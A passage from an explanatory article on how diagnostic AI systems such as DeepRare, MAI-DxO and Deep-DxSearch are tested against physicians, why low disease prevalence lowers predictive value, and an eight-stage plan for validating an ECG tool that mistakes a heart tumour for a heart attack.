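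The developers also compared DeepRare with five physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, on 163 difficult cases. DeepRare's first diagnosis was right in 64.4% of cases (about 105) and the physicians' in 54.6% (about 89). If we treat these as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −1 to 20 percentage points, so the lead could be large or close to nothing. Because both diagnosed the same cases, a paired analysis might narrow that range. ICT&health's *DeepRare AI outperforms physicians in rare disease diagnosis* notes that the physicians had the same clinical information as the system. That makes the comparison fair, but it also removes one of a doctor's main advantages, the ability to examine the patient and ask more questions.

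DeepRare can choose from many more diagnoses than the heart tool, but its list is still limited. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), which comes from the developers of a different rare-disease system, puts DeepRare's scope at 3,134 diseases, less than half of the roughly 7,000 known rare disorders. A system that ranks rare diseases may also be unsuited to the woman's case, because her tumour may have been an ordinary lung cancer, which is not rare.

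DeepRare's references are an improvement on a percentage alone. Ten specialists checked them in 180 cases, three per case, and rated them 95.4% accurate on average, but a diagnosis can still be wrong when its references are good.

However, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, found that language models still trail traditional rare-disease software. This finding may be compatible with DeepRare's results, because DeepRare gives its language model specialised tools. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) welcomes DeepRare's approach but cautions that its clinical impact "remains to be proven".

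### Leads for cases that specialists could not solve

Testing a system on undiagnosed patients comes closer to clinical use. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tested o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model, on 376 people whose earlier genetic tests had not led to a diagnosis. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes the method.

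For each person, the team assembled standard symptom terms, age and sex, sometimes a clinician's notes, and a filtered table of genetic variants. They asked the model to give the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it. At least two team members reviewed each candidate. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as a cause or likely cause of disease, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team reported the result to the family.

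| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

One of the 18 was a woman named Kyra, whose muscles began to weaken when she was nine. She learned the cause, a very rare muscle disease, about a week before her 28th birthday. In another case, the model inferred that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although its input listed no such deletion. It had linked a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion.

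Other doctors had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the results had not reached the record that the team reviewed. That leaves 11 new diagnoses, or 2.9% of the cases. Finding the other seven is still useful to a hospital that has lost track of a patient's result, but it is evidence of good searching more than of good diagnosis.

ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) describes the study as if it had started with the 18 patients who received diagnoses, and omits the other 358. The researchers did not measure how much work the unsuccessful candidate explanations created. If the model proposed one explanation per case, reviewers would have considered about 21 for every confirmed diagnosis. That was manageable because nobody was waiting for emergency treatment and no family heard of a candidate before a laboratory had confirmed it. An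 emergency doctor has no comparable check before using a model's answer to treat a patient.

The model also rated its own confidence. On cases with known answers, its ratings averaged 85.6 when it was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. This gap is useful, but the team had also used these cases to refine the prompt, and OpenAI notes that the ratings are not calibrated probabilities.

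### A simulated consultation

DeepRare and o3 started from information that somebody else had gathered. A doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, and Microsoft built its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to make those decisions too. In MAI-DxO, several AI agents play a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses, challenge one another, ask questions and order tests until they settle on an answer.

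Microsoft's researchers published an evaluation of their AI diagnosis tool in *Science* in October 2026. They turned 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency records into step-by-step exercises. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), the tool correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 36.1% and 46.8% for generalist physicians.

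The "4 times" in that headline compares 83% with the 22% that doctors scored on the journal cases without reference materials. Doctors who could look things up scored 36%, which makes the ratio 2.3, and in the emergency cases it was 1.7. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* adds that the doctors worked alone, without the specialists or teams who usually handle such difficult cases. The comparison therefore shows that the system outperforms a generalist working alone on cases that would normally go to specialists.

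Most of the accuracy came from the underlying language model. GPT-5 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.9% of the journal cases at an estimated $8,400 in tests per case. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that adding the orchestrator cut the cost by about $3,000 but raised accuracy by only four percentage points, and that it made almost no difference in the emergency cases. Microsoft replied that gains naturally shrink as models approach the maximum score. Weaker models did gain more, with Gemini 2.5 Flash rising from 46.4% alone to nearly 69% with the orchestrator.

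GPT-5 may have seen some of the journal cases in training, because they were already published. The emergency records are less likely to have been in its training data, because researchers need permission to use them. GPT-5 scored high on those records, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The larger limitation is that no patients took part in the tests. *Microsoft says its AI shows 'higher diagnostic accuracy' than doctors in tests* (2026) explains that when the system asked a question, another AI agent looked up the answer in the case file. Real patients forget things and misunderstand questions, and some don't mention a symptom such as weight loss because they are pleased about it. Microsoft plans a test at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care.

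### Stopping too soon

The accuracy scores don't explain why broad systems make errors. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined the errors of their own system, Deep-DxSearch, in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*. Its language model, like DeepRare's, searches for evidence before answering. It can look up disease profiles, find similar patients in a database of more than 150,000 records and search the literature.

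They took 216 cases in which the right disease was missing from the system's top five, half involving common diseases and half rare ones. Three outside physicians judged what had gone wrong in each case and could name more than one cause. The counts below are averages across the three physicians.

| Cause of failure | Common diseases (108 cases) | Rare diseases (108 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Settled on a diagnosis too early | 24 | 31 |
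| Failed to separate competing diagnoses | 12 | 18.7 |
| Missed the key features | 20 | 15 |
| The "correct" answer was itself debatable | 40 | 15.3 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that rare diseases expose weaknesses in strategy and reasoning, while failures on common diseases have more to do with unclear input and poor searches. The first two rows point that way, but with 108 cases in each column, differences of about seven could easily be chance. Only the last row shows a clear difference. Setting aside the cases with a debatable answer leaves 68 common and about 93 rare failures, and the system stopped too early in about a third of each. These figures are approximate because the causes can overlap, but they suggest that settling too early, as the woman's doctor did, is a general fault of the system.

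Training may be part of the cause. Zheng and colleagues trained the system by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and receives a reward for good results. When they rewarded only the final diagnosis, the system took about three steps per case. When they also rewarded it for finding useful evidence, it took more than five and became more accurate. Rewarding only the diagnosis does little to reinforce further searching once the system has a plausible answer.

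Deep-DxSearch helped doctors despite this fault. Three physicians diagnosed 150 cases with an average accuracy of 45.6% alone and 69.1% with the system. The gain is large, but it comes from only three people and is an average over the system's good and bad advice. Doctors who benefit from good advice can still follow bad advice, as the trials of language models with planted errors showed.

### One patient in 2,000

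A more basic problem is the choice of patients in the tests. If every patient has a rare disease, the system can err only by missing the disease or naming the wrong one. Such a test cannot measure specificity, because it includes no healthy people for whom the system could raise a false alarm.

Suppose that a disease affects 1 person in 2,000, and that a system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% for it. Among 200,000 people, 100 have the disease and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 199,900, which is 9,995 people. The PPV, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is

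$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}995} \approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99 of every 100 alarms are false. The same system looks very different in other groups.

| Share of tested people who have the disease | PPV |
|---|---|
| All of them (a test set of patients with the disease) | 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% |
| 1 in 20 (perhaps a specialist clinic) | 48.6% |
| 1 in 2,000 (the general population) | 0.9% |

For half of the alarms to be correct in the general population, the specificity would have to be about 99.955%. To show with 95% confidence that a system reaches that specificity, researchers would need to test it on about 6,700 people without the disease and see no false alarms.

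One argument for broad systems is that they look for all rare diseases at once, and these diseases together affect about 300 million people, or nearly 4% of the world's population. If the same sensitivity and specificity applied to the question "does this person have any rare disease?", the PPV would be about 40%. But the system must then name the disease. If it did so correctly 57% of the time, as DeepRare does from symptoms alone, fewer than a quarter of the alarms would name the right disease.

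Doctors at a genetics clinic can largely avoid the problem, because other doctors have already selected their patients. It becomes serious when a hospital searches everyone's records. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for doing this and notes that existing tools often rely on patients whom someone has already identified. The main tests of Deep-DxSearch, DeepRare and o3 all used people with a diagnosis to find or a strong reason to look for one. Even Microsoft's emergency cases came only from patients ill enough to be admitted, so they leave out everyone doctors sent home.

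Sixth Tone reports that DeepRare's developers plan to validate the system on another 20,000 rare-disease cases. That would give a much more precise estimate of how often it finds the right disease, but would not show how often it suggests a rare disease to someone with a cold.

A low PPV can be acceptable if the next step is cheap and low-risk. In the heart tool's hypothetical test, ten of 10,000 breathless patients had a tumour that disturbed the ECG. A broad system with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms. If each alarm led to a bedside ultrasound, the hospital would do about 57 scans for each tumour it found, which many doctors would consider worthwhile. But if each alarm led to a biopsy or stopped an emergency catheterisation, the false alarms could do more harm than the missed tumours.

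### What the system would know about her

A broad system can identify the woman's cancer, but only if it receives the relevant symptoms. Her doctor had noticed the cough and weight loss. If he never typed them into the record, DeepRare would have had only breathlessness, chest tightness and an abnormal ECG to work from, and a heart attack is a reasonable reading of those. MAI-DxO could have asked about other symptoms. The planned hospital test could help answer questions such as whether it would have done so before settling on a heart attack.

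Deep-DxSearch and the model in the emergency study worked from text alone, so they depended on someone else's reading of any ECG. At the woman's hospital, that reading was the heart tool's "heart attack, 94%". If a broad system treated this label as a finding, it would be reasoning from the narrow tool's mistake, so its agreement would not confirm the diagnosis. The hospital could test how much the label affects the system's answer by running it on the same record with and without the heart tool's printout.

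## A validation plan that would catch the heart tool's error

Before a doctor relies on any diagnostic software, the hospital needs to know how it handles patients like the woman with cancer. For the heart tool, a thorough test would have eight stages. The early stages use stored ECGs and are fairly cheap, while the later ones involve live patients and can take years. A hospital needs both because hardly any emergency patients have tumours, so a single test can't include plenty of tumour patients and still resemble an emergency department.

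### Stage 1: List the diseases that could reach the tool

The list of mimics has to be drawn from all the patients whose ECGs the tool will read, not only those in the cardiology department that supplied its three labels. Records of false alarms are a good starting point. Among the 314 patients with raised troponin and no culprit artery, Sharkey and colleagues counted 14 named conditions, including sepsis (10 patients), respiratory failure (9), blood clots in the lungs (2), cancer (2) and a torn aorta (1).

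Which of these matter most depends on potential harm as well as frequency. Only one patient had a torn aorta, but it belongs near the top of the list because the blood thinners that help in a heart attack could kill someone with that condition.

The list should also include heart attack patients with unusual ECGs. In the same study, Queen of Hearts detected 93.8% of heart attacks with a culprit artery, but only 20 of 35 (57%) in patients with left bundle branch block. Excluding those 35 patients would raise the overall figure only to 94.5%, so the weakness is easy to miss unless they are analysed separately.

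For each disease on the list, the makers should write down what the tool ought to return. They would quickly find that they had no label for a heart tumour. But the list will never be complete. In 24 of the 314 patients, the final diagnosis was "undetermined".

### Stage 2: Build a separate test set of mimics

The American study included two patients with cancer. Even if the model had been right about both, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such patients would run from about 16% to 100%, because a model that is right 16% of the time would get both right about once in 40 attempts.

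A larger number of cases narrows the range. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ unrelated cases is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Roughly 30 tumour cases with no errors would give a bound of about 10%, enough to support a claim that the tool is wrong on fewer than one tumour in ten. This bound allows a 5% chance of error on one side only. The interval for the two patients allows 2.5% on each side, and that stricter convention would require 36 cases for the same claim.

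At a rate of two cancer patients per 2,523 activations, a hospital group would need about 37,800 activations to find 30 cancer patients. The three centres took five years to record 2,523 activations, so they would need 75 years. This estimate is uncertain because a count of two is compatible with true rates that would require from about 10,500 to 310,000 activations. We also don't know whether either patient's cancer had reached the heart.

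The practical alternative is an enriched test set, in which researchers include far more tumour patients than a hospital would normally see. Thirty is the bare minimum because it allows for no errors, and even a good tool may make one. The table shows how many cases would support the same claim (an error rate below 10%) if the plan allowed for a few errors.

| Errors allowed | Tumour cases needed | Chance that a tool with a true error rate of 2% passes |
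|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% |

A tool with a 2% error rate would therefore fail a 29-case test nearly half the time. The makers should choose the number of cases and the pass mark in advance, so that they can't keep adding cases until the result looks good.

A validation set needs far fewer cases to reveal a frequent error than to show that a tool is reliable. The heart tool is wrong on every tumour like the woman's, so the first one in the set would reveal the error. Even if the tool were wrong on only half of these tumours, testing it on five of them would give a 97% chance of seeing at least one error.

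Researchers would do better to search scan and pathology records for patients with heart tumours than to take cases from published reports. They could then retrieve the ECG each patient had on arrival, whatever it looked like. Doctors wrote up the published cases because the ECGs looked so much like heart attacks, so a tool's error rate on them would probably be higher than its error rate on heart tumours in general. Each patient should contribute only one ECG, because ten traces from the same person provide little more evidence than one.

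Success on tumours would not show how the tool handles torn aortas, so each important mimic needs its own group of cases. Twenty mimics with 29 cases each would require 580 patients. Several hospitals could build the set together and use it to test every maker's ECG software. They would need to keep the cases private, because a developer who could adjust a tool to them would soon have one that passed the test but failed on new patients.

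### Working out the PPV for a real clinic

An enriched set can't give the PPV directly, because the researchers chose how many patients with each disease to include. Suppose a set contains 100 patients with heart disease, 100 with tumours that disturb the ECG and 100 with neither. The heart tool flags 95, 100 and 5 of them, respectively. Its PPV in the set is 95 out of 200, or 47.5%, but a different mix would have given a different figure.

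To estimate the PPV for a clinic, researchers keep the share flagged in each group and replace the artificial mix with the clinic's own:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{w_h f_h}{w_h f_h + w_t f_t + w_o f_o}$$

Here $f$ is the share of a group that the tool flags and $w$ is that group's share of the clinic's patients. The letters $h$, $t$ and $o$ stand for patients with heart disease, patients with tumours and other patients.

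| Group | Share flagged | Share of the test set | Share in the emergency department | Share at the lung clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 95% | 33.3% | 10% | 2% |
| Tumour that disturbs the ECG | 100% | 33.3% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 33.3% | 89.9% | 88% |
| **Resulting PPV** | | **47.5%** | **67.4%** | **11.7%** |

The last two figures match those from the earlier hypothetical tests of the heart tool, but here they come from only 300 patients, which would be too few in practice. Five flags among 100 "neither" patients are compatible with a true flag rate of about 1.6% to 11.3%. Because that group makes up nearly 90% of emergency department patients, the PPV there could be anywhere from 48% to 86%. Researchers should estimate the flag rate for ordinary patients from a much larger sample and use the enriched set only for the rare diseases.

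Reweighting corrects the balance between the groups but not a biased choice of patients within a group. If all 100 tumour cases came from published reports, the 100% in the table might be too high for any clinic. Errors on tumours also barely change the PPV. If tumours were ten times as common in the emergency department, the PPV would fall only from 67% to about 64%, so the makers should publish the error rate on tumours separately.

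### Stage 3: Test the tool on consecutive patients

The next stage is external validation on every eligible patient who arrives over some period at hospitals that played no part in building the tool. This provides the real mix of diseases needed for reweighting and measures the tool's errors on common conditions. The researchers should not drop patients because their diagnosis was awkward, as happened with the 314 patients in the American study.

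Patients can also drop out for more ordinary reasons, such as a missing ECG, which led Sharkey and colleagues to exclude 145 of 2,668 patients. That is only 5.4% of the total, but more than the 133 patients used to calculate the published specificity. If many of the missing ECGs came from false alarms, the true specificity could have been quite different. Researchers can check how much this matters by recalculating the results twice, first counting the tool as wrong on all the missing cases and then counting it as right.

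This stage would reveal whether the tool mistakes every inflamed heart for a heart attack, but it would probably not reveal the fault with tumours, since a study of 2,500 patients might include two tumours or none.

### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

Researchers check the tool's answers against a reference standard, the diagnosis they accept as correct. If that diagnosis is wrong, as it could have been for the man with lung cancer who received stents, they will score the tool as correct when it mistakes a tumour for a heart attack.

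Suppose 40 patients at a group of hospitals had tumours that disturbed the ECG. Doctors recognised 30 of them and recorded the other ten as heart attacks. The tool gets the 30 right and mistakes the ten for heart attacks, as the doctors did. This is plausible because a tool trained on doctors' diagnoses is likely to misread the traces that doctors misread. When researchers search the records for tumours, they find only the 30, see no errors and claim an error rate below 10%, when the true rate is 25%. The other ten patients are counted as heart attacks, which slightly raises the tool's measured sensitivity.

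Collecting more cases would not help. With 300 recognised tumours and 100 unrecognised ones, the researchers would claim an error rate below 1%, but the true rate would still be 25%. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a method for judging studies of medical prediction models, distinguishes bias from imprecision. Imprecision comes from a small sample and shrinks as the sample grows, whereas bias is a systematic error that remains.

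Rastall, in *AI on AI*, gives a similar example from neurology. Doctors who mistake a stroke for an inner-ear problem often send the patient home without an MRI. Unless the patient returns to the same hospital and somebody notices the connection, the wrong diagnosis stays in the records as correct. An AI trained on those records can't distinguish the missed stroke from a real inner-ear problem. Rastall recommends building datasets of systematically verified diagnoses, with long-term follow-up across several health systems.

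For the heart tool, at least two specialists should settle each diagnosis without seeing the ECG or the tool's output. They should use the angiogram, repeated troponin tests, an ultrasound scan of the heart and the patient's later records. In the American study, the cardiologist performing the emergency procedure decided whether there was a culprit artery, and no central laboratory checked the decision. That cardiologist would normally have known that the ECG suggested a heart attack, which could influence how they judged a doubtful narrowing.

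The woman's doctors found her cancer after six weeks, so a study that closed each case at 30 days would have recorded her as having had a heart attack. Following patients for six months would be safer. Scanning every patient's heart would be better still, but if that costs too much, the researchers could scan a random sample and estimate how many tumours the ordinary records miss.

### Stage 4: Test whether the tool can decline to answer

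The heart tool would fail this stage because it has no way to abstain. Its makers could add one, using a cut-off or a detector of unfamiliar traces. They would then need to test it on ordinary heart attacks as well as the mimics, because a tool that always abstained would make no errors on tumours but would be useless.

How researchers count abstentions can change the results considerably. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with heart disease, the revised tool abstains on 100 and flags 860 of the other 900. If the researchers ignore the abstentions, its sensitivity is 95.6%. If they count all 1,000 patients, it is 86.0%. The second figure is more useful to a hospital, because a patient with a blocked artery still needs a quick decision when the tool abstains.

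The makers must fix the cut-off before they see the test cases, and they can't use the same tumours to build and test the detector. Even a fair test may show that no cut-off separates some tumours from heart attacks. The makers would then know to stop adjusting the detector and instead ask the doctor about weight loss or a history of cancer.

### What the published standards require

Researchers have written several standards for studies of this sort. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) lists what authors should report. Sounderajah and colleagues developed the list with more than 240 experts and other interested people. According to *AUDIT-AI*, the protocol of another study, it has 40 main items, of which 14 are new and four are revised from the 2015 standard for diagnostic tests.

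Several of these items would help a reader spot the heart tool's error. Authors should report whether they enrolled consecutive patients, how they handled unclear results, and which other diseases the patients without the target condition had. They should also describe any analysis of the tool's errors and state whether the tool stores its outputs for later checking.

But a checklist can't force anyone to do the work. One study of an AI test that uses sound recordings comes with a completed copy, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*. It gives a location in the paper for most items, but the entries for intended sample size, error analysis and stored outputs are blank. STARD-AI also sets no minimum number of mimics, so a study of the heart tool could satisfy it with only two cancer patients, as long as it reported that number accurately.

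The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) aims for similarly complete reporting of studies that develop or test prediction models. PROBAST+AI (Moons and colleagues) goes further because its users judge whether a study's results are likely to be biased. It has 18 questions for assessing a test of a finished model, including whether the choice of patients produced a representative dataset, whether the people deciding the diagnosis did so without knowing the model's inputs, and whether the sample was large enough. An assessor would have good reason to answer "no" to the first for a study that excluded 314 difficult patients.

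When researchers artificially balance their data so that a rare disease becomes more common, reviewers using PROBAST+AI also check whether the model was then tested on unadjusted data. By the same logic, the enriched set can supplement the consecutive patients but can't replace them.

### Stage 5: Show doctors the tool's wrong answers

The first four stages test the software alone, but the woman lost six weeks because her doctor stopped looking for another explanation. A reader study should therefore give doctors realistic case files, with details such as a cough and weight loss, and let them order tests. The main result would be how often they order a heart ultrasound or CT scan for the tumour patients, with and without the tool's label.

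Suppose doctors order a scan for 60% of tumour patients when there is no label and for 40% when they see "heart attack, 94%". To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study needs about 94 readings of tumour cases under each condition. Readings by the same doctor tend to be similar, so a realistic target is closer to 120 per condition. Thirty doctors could provide these if each read eight tumour cases, four with the label and four without.

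The researchers should scatter the eight tumour cases among perhaps 70 others in which the tool is usually right. If half the labels were wrong, the doctors would learn to distrust the tool, and the study would underestimate the danger. One wrong label in ten is still far more than they would see at work, but at the true rate of one tumour per thousand patients, each doctor would have to read thousands of files to see eight tumours.

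This stage could show that the label stops doctors from looking further, and that a new warning or a different layout helps. However, doctors who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would on a night shift, and no patient's health depends on their answers.

### Stage 6: Run the tool silently

In a silent trial, the tool reads the ECGs of live patients, but the doctors treating them don't see its output, so a wrong label can't change their treatment. The hospital can test how well the tool handles badly placed electrodes, repeated recordings and ECG machines that its makers never used. It can also count how many alarms the staff would have received each day.

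*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) warns that even small differences between the training data and a clinic's patients can change a system's performance significantly. Queen of Hearts, for example, had a sensitivity of 93.8% in the American study but only 52% in the Swedish emergency departments. A hospital that had read only the American study could detect such a drop with a silent trial, before its doctors started to rely on a "not OMI" result.

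Rastall describes an Epic sepsis model that missed many cases. Doctors soon noticed because patients with sepsis get worse quickly in hospital. A patient whose cancer the heart tool labels as a heart attack may not get noticeably worse for weeks, so the silent trial needs the same careful follow-up as the external validation. If the trial included 10,000 breathless patients and ten had tumours like the woman's, the heart tool would get all ten wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate on them would be about 69% to 100%, easily high enough to stop its release. But the hospital would find these errors only if it had scanned those patients.

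Hiding the output can also harm patients. In a fully silent trial, Louie Quiros, the EchoNext patient whose doctors mistook heart failure for asthma, would have stayed at home using his inhaler. As a compromise, an independent doctor could review the hidden results each day, after the treating doctors have made their decisions, and recall anyone in serious danger. Researchers could still compare the doctors' first decisions with the tool's output, but they could no longer observe what would have happened to the recalled patients without the recall.

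A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to the tool. The tool would have given the woman's ECG the same wrong label, but her doctor would have kept thinking about her cough.

### Stage 7: Measure what happens to patients

Once the tool has passed these tests, a few doctors can start using it under close supervision. Vasey and colleagues wrote their guideline, DECIDE-AI, for this period, when a system first affects real decisions. It has 27 items and focuses on safety, usefulness on a small scale, how people use the system, and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the list, under which authors should describe the intended patients and users and explain where the system fits into a patient's care. For the heart tool, they would have to state whether a flag leads straight to treatment or to another test.

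A randomised trial can then compare hospitals that use the tool with hospitals that don't. Randomising hospitals is better than randomising individual patients, because a doctor who learns something from the tool may apply it to all their patients. In 2022, Vasey and colleagues found little high-quality evidence that AI systems improved doctors' performance or patients' outcomes, even though some systems matched experts in laboratory tests.

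Such trials have to be large. In the American study, 6.3% of patients with a culprit artery died within 30 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5.3%, a trial would need about 8,600 patients in each group, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. At that study's cancer rate, about 14 of the 17,200 patients would have cancer, or seven in each group. Even if the tool delayed the diagnosis of all seven in its group, the death rate would hardly change.

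The researchers should therefore also measure the time to a correct diagnosis for patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, and examine individual errors. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* notes that CONSORT-AI, the reporting standard for such trials, covers error analysis and how doctors interact with the system.

### Stage 8: Monitor the tool and review individual cases

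After release, a hospital can track how many patients the tool flags and how often the diagnosis proves correct. This would reveal a faulty ECG machine or a bad software update, but not the tool's error with tumour patients. In the hypothetical emergency department, the ten tumour patients raise the share of patients flagged only from 14.0% to 14.1%.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* proposes to add a review of individual cases, modelled on the morbidity and mortality conferences at which surgeons discuss deaths and complications without assigning blame. Staff first record the tool, the patient's situation, the input and output, what a safe output would have been, and what the doctor did. They also save the software version and the logs, if they can obtain them. A panel then classifies the case in four steps. For the woman with cancer, the result might look like this:

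| Step | What the panel records | The woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition that exposed the weakness | A tumour that disturbed the ECG |
| Mechanism | How the tool or the way people used it created the risk | No suitable label and no option to abstain |
| Clinical pathway | How this affected the patient's care | The doctor stopped investigating, and the cancer went untreated for six weeks |
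| Corrective action | What the hospital or maker will change | A heart ultrasound for flagged patients with unexplained weight loss |

The panel gives each action an owner and a deadline. This keeps the panel from blaming only the software or only the doctor, since both contributed to the woman's delay.

The evidence for the method is still thin. Two clinicians applied the four steps to five example cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both were authors of the paper. The examples also involved language models giving advice about medicines, not a classifier with fixed labels. The authors say nobody has yet tested the method prospectively.

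They also point out that a review can begin only if somebody suspects that AI contributed to an error. To find cases nobody suspects, a hospital could check each month's new diagnoses of chest cancer against the tool's flags from the previous six months. Some matches would be genuine heart attacks in people who also had cancer, so a doctor would need to read each file. The hospital could add confirmed errors to the enriched test set and run every new version of the tool on them before installing it.

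### The cost of waiting

Patients may suffer if a hospital withholds a useful tool while testing it. In the Swedish study, Queen of Hearts found blocked or nearly blocked arteries in about 136 more patients than the standard criteria did, or 55 in every 10,000 people tested. Many of them would have received the right diagnosis anyway after a troponin test or a second ECG, so the number who would benefit is smaller and still unknown. But if more than ten would benefit, and a late diagnosis is as harmful for them as for patients with tumours, a year's delay would do more harm than misreading ten tumours.

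This is a good argument against completing all eight stages before any patient can benefit, but a much weaker one against the first four, which mostly use stored ECGs and could be finished in months if the hospitals already have reliable follow-up. The heart tool would fail on the first tumour in the enriched set, long before anyone had to pay for a trial. During the large trial, half the hospitals would use the tool, so they wouldn't have to wait for the results.

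The makers could also reasonably release the tool after testing it on fewer tumour cases if a flag leads only to an ultrasound scan and not directly to treatment.

In the meantime, the hospital could protect patients by scanning the heart of anyone who has both a flag from the tool and a warning sign such as unexplained weight loss. Suppose, as before, that 500 of 10,000 emergency patients have a warning sign, including all ten with tumours. If the tool flags those ten and, at its usual rate, 14% of the other 490, the hospital would do about 79 extra scans, or eight for each tumour patient. For patients who may have a blocked artery, the team would have to do the scan while preparing for catheterisation, to avoid delaying it. The rule also works only if staff ask about weight loss and record the answer.
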